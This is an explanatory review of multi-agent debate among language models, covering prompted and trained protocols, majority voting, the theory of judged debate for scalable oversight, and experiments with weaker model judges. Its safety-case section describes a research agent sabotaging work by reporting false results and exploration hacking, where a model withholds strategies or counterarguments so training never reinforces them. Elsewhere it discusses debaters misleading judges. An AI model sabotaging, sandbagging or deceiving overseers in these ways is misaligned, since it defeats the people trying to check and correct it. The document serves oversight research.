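# Debate and committee deliberation among language models, and how prompt-only protocols compare with trained frameworks

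## What the protocols are and what makes one heavier than another

In debate and committee deliberation, several language models, or several copies of one model, argue, criticise one another or vote before producing a single answer. Some protocols consist only of written instructions, while others train the models for their roles, which takes data, computing power and control over the model. The field is young. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found 14 studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, with a search that ended in July 2025. Most of this work aims at better answers, but some also aims at auditability, because an outsider might be able to check from the transcript how a decision was reached.

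### Basic terms

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A user or program sends the model a prompt, which often opens with standing instructions called the system message. A model call is one exchange in which the model receives a prompt and returns text. The context is everything available to the model during that call: the instructions, the question, any earlier text included with them, and the words produced so far. Providers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually charge for both the tokens read and the tokens written.

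Models normally choose each token partly at random, so copies of a single model can give different answers to the same question. The copies, which researchers call instances or agents, share their weights, but each has its own context. A persona is the character that instructions give an agent, such as a cautious physician or a sceptical accountant. Motger and colleagues distinguish it from the agent's role, which is its function in the proceedings, such as debater, judge or summariser.

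Anyone can download and alter a model with open weights, while a closed model is available only through its provider's service. Closed access also limits what researchers can observe. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran committees that mixed the closed GPT-5.6 Terra with the open Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, and measured the probabilities behind each answer only for the open models.

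In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. The model can learn this way without worked solutions to copy, but it needs a source of rewards, and much of what follows depends on how reliable that source is.

### Two purposes under one word

In one sense of the word, debate is a way to help a judge check an answer that is hard to check alone. Two debaters argue in front of the judge, who may be a person or a model, and each tries to expose the other's errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Below, "judged debate" refers to this kind of debate.

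In the other sense, peer debate, several instances answer a question, read one another's answers and revise, without needing to convince anyone outside the group. The hope is that the joint answer will be better than any of them would have given alone. If the members also have assigned roles or personas and a rule for reaching a joint decision, they form a committee. Qian makes the same distinction between oversight and answer generation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does too, and puts "debate" in quotation marks when it means round-robin discussion followed by a vote.

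Judged debate succeeds if the judge's verdicts become more accurate, and peer debate succeeds if the answers do, so the two need different measurements. A protocol with a judge can serve either purpose. One designated agent makes the final decision in 39.1% of the approaches that Motger and colleagues surveyed, and many of those approaches aim to improve the answers.

### Four levels

Either kind of debate can be light (easy to set up) or heavy (demanding). The table lists the arrangements from lightest to heaviest.

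| Arrangement | Access to weights | Data and judge | Code | Calls per question | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, several personas | None | None | None | One | Anyone with a chat window |
| Many calls, fixed prompts | None | None, though a prompted judge is possible | A short script | Agents times rounds, plus any judge | Anyone who can call a model from a program |
| A scheme with a learned part | Only to the learned part | Correct answers or human verdicts to learn from | Training code for that part | Varies, and may fall | A team with labelled data and some machine-learning skill |
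| Debaters trained by reward | Full access to the debaters | Many questions, and a judge or answer key to supply rewards | Reinforcement-learning code and specialised chips | Many in training, as few as one afterwards | Model developers, and research groups working on small open models |

A protocol is prompt-only if it consists entirely of instructions, however many model calls it makes, and a trained framework if any of its components learns from data.

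*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a simple arithmetic problem that illustrates the difference. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. Models of 2026 have no trouble with such problems, but the protocols work the same way on hard ones.

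*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt that makes one model play several personas in a single call. The prompt contains a general instruction and two worked examples, and it takes the model through three stages. First, the model lists the participants the task calls for, always including an "AI Assistant" as leader. The participants then offer what they know. Finally, the assistant drafts an answer, collects criticism from the others and redrafts until nobody objects. For the chest of gems, the output might introduce an arithmetic teacher and a careful reader. The teacher works out that there are 140 rubies, the assistant drafts a total, and the reader confirms that the doubling applies to the rubies. The model writes the whole exchange, including the final answer of 595, as one continuous piece of text.

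In a one-call protocol, the same model writes every persona's lines, and each persona's words are in the context when the model writes the next. An early misreading can therefore affect every persona that follows. Motger and colleagues exclude self-reflection by a single agent from their definition of debate, and a one-call protocol is close to what they exclude. It also depends heavily on the model's ability to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues found gains with GPT-4 but none with GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama-2-13b-chat, though all three models have long been superseded.

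Du and colleagues used fixed prompts and gave each agent its own call and context. On the gem problem, one agent reached 225 by trial and error and another reached 595. A script then pasted the answers into each agent's context with a prompt for "an updated response". The first agent corrected its ruby count to 140 but repeated part of its earlier mistake, subtracting 35 again when it counted the emeralds, and so arrived at 560. After a second exchange, both agents gave 595.

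Du and colleagues used only the models' text output, with the same prompt templates for all their tasks. Methods that need only text output can run on closed models, which 43.7% of the approaches in the survey by Motger and colleagues rely on exclusively. Small changes in wording matter. When Du and colleagues told agents to treat the other answers as "additional advice" rather than as the basis for a new response, the debates ran longer and ended in better solutions.

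A script can also impose much more structure than this. In Qian's committees, two or three members first answer independently. Each later turn replies to one earlier contribution, and the member writing it is told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, changed only the system message of a medical debate, so that every agent had to tie each claim to a named medical fact and state whether it agreed with a specific claim by another agent. The number of calls stayed the same and the output grew by about 9%. The script also needs a rule for stopping. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared three kinds of rules, in which the agents vote, talk until they agree, or leave the decision to a judge.

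A heavier protocol uses more tokens. Three agents that answer once and revise once make six calls, and the later calls are longer because each agent reads what the others wrote. With n agents, every round of revision adds n(n − 1) copied answers to the prompts, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) gives the general rule that the amount of copied text grows with the number of rounds times the square of the number of agents. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, measured the total tokens used by one prompted debate scheme. On grade-school arithmetic, a single step-by-step answer took 618 tokens on average and a debate took 3,446. Across their six sets of questions, the debates used roughly four to six times as many tokens as the single answers.

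Fan and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide whether a debate is worth holding, which cut token use by up to 92%. The language model first answers alone, then has to argue for a different answer, and gives a confidence score for each side. A program extracts 41 features from this text, including hedging words, readability, and counts of nouns and verbs. The network turns these features into a score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below a threshold, the debate goes ahead; otherwise the first answer stands. The language model's own weights never change, so the method suits closed models, but the network has to learn from answers already marked right or wrong. A team without such answers, or with questions very unlike those in the training data, has less reason to trust the network's decisions.

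The judge can also be trained. Irving and colleagues suggested this because people have too little time to judge every debate, and a model that predicts their verdicts could judge most of them.

When **debaters are trained by reward**, the debate changes the model as well as the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind both to write solutions as "Alice" and to critique them as "Bob". A weaker model with frozen weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

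Suppose the chest-of-gems problem came up in such a run. Alice answers 225, and Bob points out that 35 fewer than 175 is 140, so there cannot be 40 rubies. If seven of the eight votes now go against Alice, she receives 0.125 and Bob 0.875. The algorithm then adjusts their shared weights to make solutions like hers rarer and critiques like his more common. Nobody tells the model that the answer is 595. In the debate runs, the reward followed the judge's votes even when they were wrong, and Kenton and colleagues used answer keys only to measure results.

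Training for debate requires a lot. Kenton and colleagues had a large stock of contest-style mathematics problems, full control of the weights, and a proprietary training algorithm. To keep the two sides in balance, they also penalised critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words and cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a quarter. Kaesberg remarks that only major corporations have the staff, computing resources and money to train the largest models, but a university laboratory can manage smaller versions. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes training three agents, built on open models of two to four billion weights, with 1,500 questions and one graphics processor per agent. Even at that scale, *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which prepares a four-billion-weight model for peer debate, reports that the debate examples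 themselves require additional computation.

Trained debaters may follow the same script as untrained ones. In *MADA-RL* (2026), some agents answer and others read the answers and revise, much as in the scheme of Du and colleagues, and only the rewards used to train the critics are new. A heavy scheme can also be light to use. Irving and colleagues point out that, after training, the system can answer without debating. A scripted debate takes almost no work to set up but must be run again for every question, while a trained debater needs a lot of compute for training but may then answer in one call. Which uses less compute overall depends on the number of questions.

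### Voting and independence

A group of models can also reach a decision without exchanging arguments. The models answer the question in separate calls, and the most common answer is chosen. This is called majority voting, or self-consistency when a single model supplies all the answers. It is also the most popular way to decide the outcome of a debate. Motger and colleagues could identify a decision rule for 97 approaches, and 46.4% of those used majority voting.

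The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). If three voters each choose correctly between two options 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For three voters with accuracy p, this probability is 3p² − 2p³. At 60% accuracy per voter, a majority of five is right 68.3% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows.

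The gain from majority voting depends on two conditions. The voters must be right more often than wrong, because voting makes a weak group less accurate. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. The voters must also be independent, which is much harder to achieve. Peer debate removes this independence by design, because every agent reads the others' answers after the first round. The 64.8% figure then no longer applies, and the debate has to make up for the lost independence by improving the individual answers.

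Keeping the voters apart does not guarantee independence either. People who never communicate still tend to err together if they share evidence or ways of thinking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Copies of one model share all their weights, and 81.5% of the approaches in the survey by Motger and colleagues used a single underlying model for every agent in a debate. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily advice on whether to buy or sell large American stocks. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy.

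## The 2018 debate proposal and the assumptions behind its guarantee

A majority vote does not reveal a mistake that the voters share. Judged debate is meant to expose such mistakes even to a person who could not find them alone. Irving and colleagues intended it for training, because people can reward a model reliably only if they can recognise a good output, which becomes hard once the model knows more about the task than they do.

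### The game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and during training a model plays it against itself, as AlphaZero did to learn Go.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known about the passport or the express service, but can follow each point once a debater raises it. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Holding her to her first answer keeps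 the debate on one of the enormous number of possible lines of argument. That line is good evidence about the rest only if both debaters choose their strongest statement at every turn. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot evaluate a professional's move, but can count the score at the end and see who probably plays better.

The two answers may be the same, and the rules do not require either debater to lie. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest argument should be the game's equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They also hope that training can find and stay near this equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as those trained without debate.

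### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A debate can settle a long calculation without the judge repeating it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers, which a small case can illustrate. There are 172 primes between 1 and 1,024. Suppose Alice says 173 because she wrongly counted 589. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. She correctly says 97 for the numbers up to 512, but says 76 for the rest, where there are 75. Bob disputes the count for the upper half. Alice divides that half again, claiming 39 primes from 513 to 768 and 37 above that, and Bob disputes the 39. After ten divisions only the number 589 is left, and Alice must claim that it is prime, which Bob refutes by showing that 19 × 31 = 589.

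The judge has checked ten additions and one multiplication. A range of a million numbers would need twenty halvings, and a billion would need thirty. Alice could not have defended her claim by giving true counts for both halves, because they would not add up to 173. If she had said 172 at the start, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

The same method works for a simulation with many steps. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose random events that look plausible one by one but together produce a very improbable result. The method also requires Bob to know which half is wrong.

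### The complexity analogy

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists usually treat such programs as feasible to run. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, which reads a statement and returns true or false.

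H alone can answer only questions in the class P. If a powerful model proposes a solution and H checks it, together they can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find, such as sudoku. In a debate where Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, the answer is yes if *there is* an x that H accepts *for every* y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle PSPACE, the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

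This result assumes that each debater plays optimally, finding a winning statement whenever one exists no matter how much computation the search takes, and that H never misapplies its own rules. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE. They use it to argue that, in theory, a weak judge need not limit what a strong model can learn.

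Even that depends on the model finding the winning strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most of the theory assumes debaters already know how the judge decides, and leaves out how they would learn it. In their model, the debaters have to discover the judge's rule from its verdicts. They construct cases in which two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also think AI's main advantage over people will probably be knowledge of the world that people lack, rather than raw computing power.

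### The handwritten-digit experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater always argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total, and could reveal only pixels that contained ink. They could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

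| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar free to change its digit | Honest debater wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped most when the liar had to name its digit in advance. The liar could still, in effect, choose its best lie, because the team tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted the image as lost if any of them succeeded. Most of the successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the honest debater could show only ink and could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

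The debaters in the experiment were a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so the figures show roughly what near-optimal play achieves, not whether models can learn to debate. The judge's only handicap was missing information, and every pixel revealed to it was genuine. A judge of written arguments can be given false statements, and may fail to follow the reasoning even with all the facts available. The team also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely hard to lie to the judge in informal games, but took no formal measurements.

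### Obfuscated arguments

The main theoretical objection came from trials with human debaters and judges, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020. The questions were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and many came from the book *Thinking Physics*. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they found no remedy for this.

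Bob could refute the claim that 589 is prime by naming a factor. Suppose instead that the number is hundreds of digits long and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but to identify it he would have to factor the number, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. He can only guess a range, which Alice then divides again, and he has to guess again.

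The PSPACE theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power could find the factors, but real debaters cannot. Rejecting every argument in which Bob suspects an error but cannot find it would not solve the problem, because some true arguments contain steps that are just as hard to confirm.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a patient person could check, so she has no unstated steps to hide behind. Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

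The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives a verdict on any question. The judge consults real people, but the debaters must predict what people would say. On these assumptions, an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, and it wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The result relies on cross-examination, in which the judge can question a fresh copy of a debater that has not seen the earlier exchange and so cannot adjust its answers to fit it.

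Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover cases where people's verdicts vary. Their example is a review of research on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her estimate. The guarantee depends on a number K, which limits how much a small change in people's verdicts can alter the final conclusion. The required number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the method saves little when the conclusion is highly sensitive to every step.

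The protocol also requires the complete argument to exist. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach its answer through fairly short reasoning even though a version people could check would be too long for it to produce. This is a reason to go back to dividing a question into parts and following only one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving Bob a different job. Alice, the prover, divides the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there until a human judges a final subclaim. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, her reward is proportional to the size of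 that error.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw because she cannot find it either.

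Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this protocol, Bob has a strategy against any of Alice's that keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers deserve and takes only moderately more computation than hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can secure a positive reward, but only if she can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two thirds of the studies on a drug show that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which the paper expresses as a stability value of 4 (one divided by a quarter). If the count is 50 studies out of 99, a single error reverses the conclusion. Alice loses with such a fragile argument even when its conclusion is true, so the protocol gives up some correct answers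 to avoid accepting false ones.

The guarantee is practical only when each round has few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, as the July 2026 version acknowledges.

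Those three and Brown-Cohen later wrote a simpler protocol, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again divides her claim into parts. Bob can either win by showing that the claim depends too heavily on individual parts or choose one part to pursue. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when at most half do. She must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the papers she counted in her favour. If Bob picks one of the papers she counted in her favour at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim.

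If the debate divides claims three times in this way, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim, and repeating the debate a few hundred times makes success very likely. With 99 papers at each division, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee covers every individual question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems while treating human judgement as a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies proofs by a single model, with no opponent.

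### How much human judgement a debate needs

People have limited time, so how much a judge must read matters as much as the verdict. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read across the question and transcript to decide a debate correctly. They prove that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those for which this number grows with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, they estimate that the judge must read around 20 bits.

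The figure is low because Bob chooses where the judge looks. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation. Bob gives the address of a result he says is wrong, and the judge reads the address, Alice's result there and the two values that went into it. A calculation with a million operations needs 20-bit addresses, so the judge reads 23 bits in all, and would read 43 bits for a trillion operations.

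These figures do not translate directly into hours of human work, because one query reads a single bit, whereas a person judging a written argument must understand a sentence and often its context. The proof also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the reduction in queries holds when the debaters are limited or the judge is a language model, and whether it appears in debates between real models.

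### When the judge is wrong

All of these protocols eventually rely on someone's judgement of a small claim. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they wanted to hear. They argued that debate should work once judges pass some threshold of ability, but could not say whether people are above it. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), random errors in judgement should cancel out over many training debates, but a systematic error, such as a bias that affects most people, rewards the same falsehood every time.

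Lechner and colleagues show that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can lead a debater to make many more mistakes. They describe learning problems in which a debater with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can rise to the order of d times k, whatever method the debater uses to learn. A learner that sees the correct answers, except for k corrupted ones, can keep its mistakes close to k in the long run. The debater can do worse because it sees only a verdict on an argument, never the correct answer. These are worst cases constructed for a proof, so they don't show how often this happens.

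A false belief that the judge already holds is one source of systematic error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this by instructing some model judges to hold a false general belief about a topic, then having them read a debate on a specific question within it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A jury of varied judges may reduce the risk. When seven judges built on a mix of models discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, but discussion among seven copies of one model did not help. Training increases the risk because debaters learn whatever wins. Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking unless the rules restrict what debaters can do.

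### What a safety argument would require

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to establish before presenting debate training as evidence that a system is safe. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. Four claims must hold:

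1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play for both sides.
2. When the debaters play that well, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Showing that the debaters have stopped improving does not establish the first claim, because a model might deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet has a reliable way to rule it out. They suggest continuing to train Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back.

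The second claim depends on the theory above. It holds only if obfuscated arguments do not win, the arguments are stable, and the judges' systematic errors are small. Buhl and colleagues add that some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising, may have no step-by-step argument. Prover-estimator debate could also fail to catch Alice using one word in different senses in different subclaims.

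To support the third claim, the developer would keep training the agent by debate while the agent is in use. For the fourth, the developer would estimate how many harmful actions sabotage requires and show that the agent could not take that many before the next reset. The argument therefore does not cover settings in which one mistake could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, but they expect better methods to strengthen it.

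### What prompting leaves out

The first of these claims does not hold for prompt-only debaters, because nobody has trained them on the game. A system message can tell two models to argue honestly and expose each other's errors, but it creates no reward for doing so. The verdict does not change their weights, so a debater that misleads the judge in one debate is just as likely to do it in the next. How hard the models look for errors depends on their earlier training for other purposes.

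This changes what a judge can infer when Bob makes no objection. In the 2018 game, if Bob is playing optimally, the lack of an objection is evidence that no good one exists. A model prompted to play Bob may raise no objection because it did not search for one.

Peer debate is even further from the theorems. Its participants have no opposed interests, may change their answers at any time, and need not narrow a disagreement until someone can check it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), ordinary discussion between a person and a model also differs from the formal work on debate, because the checking is done by the person, who may do it badly, rather than by an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements. Any guarantee then requires estimates of how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person would carry it out incorrectly, and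 both rates depend on the application.

A prompt can still copy parts of the game, such as assigning opposite sides or requiring the critic to name one faulty step. The theorems do not guarantee that this will make the judge more accurate, so evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

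## Prompted debaters before a weaker judge

To stage a judged debate without training, a researcher needs a question with a known answer, two prompted debaters and a judge. Each debater's prompt contains the rules, the answer it must defend and the transcript so far. After a fixed number of rounds, usually three, the judge reads the transcript and chooses between the two answers. The researcher then compares the judge's accuracy with that of similar judges without a debate.

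### Rules and comparison conditions

In most experiments the researcher assigns the sides, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. Length limits matter because model judges tend to favour longer arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) allowed 150 words per argument, or 900 in total for a three-round debate. Its debaters could also plan in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge saw.

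Debaters can write each round simultaneously, without seeing each other's new argument, or sequentially, so that the second can answer what the first has just written. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. Some model judges also favour whichever argument appears first, or whichever appears second. To counter this, Khan and colleagues had the model judges read every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time.

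The judge also has to be weaker than the debaters in some way. Many researchers let the debaters read a story but show the judge only their arguments and short quotations that a program has checked against the text. Others give the judge and debaters the same material but use a less capable model as the judge.

Debate is compared with two baselines. In direct answering, the simpler one, the judge answers the question without help. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this condition in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training on ratings from people who cannot tell true answers from false ones. Kenton and colleagues consider it a weak baseline, since a real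 adviser would rarely be wrong half the time. A fairer version, open consultancy, has the expert argue for the answer it believes is correct.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used people as debaters. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on difficult questions about long texts. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues.

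Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the judge decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from them. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

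Khan and colleagues found the same advantage with model debaters the following year. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Judges again could not see the story. Model judges were right 48% of the time with no help, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time in the same conditions. Letting people question the debaters between rounds did not make them more accurate. Across a range of debaters, the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' persuasiveness, but it fell as consultants became more persuasive.

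Kenton and colleagues then extended the test to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Judges also did better with debate than when they answered directly without seeing the source, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. But every judge did better still when it read the source itself.

The benefit of debate mostly disappeared when no information was hidden from the judge. On the text questions without a source article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no measurable effect.

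Much of the gain in the early work therefore probably came from getting evidence to a judge who lacked it. A debater who knows the story can quote the decisive passage, and the judge may need little skill to see what it proves. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the quotation checker, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. A supervisor who has all the material but cannot follow the reasoning needs help understanding it rather than access to evidence.

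In 2024, Kenton and colleagues reported one result that favoured debate even without a hidden source. In cases where the expert argued for the answer it preferred, judges noticed its mistakes much more often if an opponent was present, but they also rejected some of its correct answers. This trade-off may be worthwhile in training, since a judge who approves a model's errors will reinforce them.

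### A critic for code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) studies debate when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees. The two then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. In the programming tests, the critic is told in its prompt that it wins by agreeing with a correct solution, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The paper compares debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

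The team used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Hidden tests or an exact answer showed whether each solution was right.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. Each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", has its own F1 score, which combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with the share of cases deserving it that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

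| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
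| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by about 7 to 16 points. The low end comes from the larger Qwen pairing, where the gain depends partly on the prompt. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. When the team removed these and some related instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which the team treats as the safer estimate. In the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed a benefit smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

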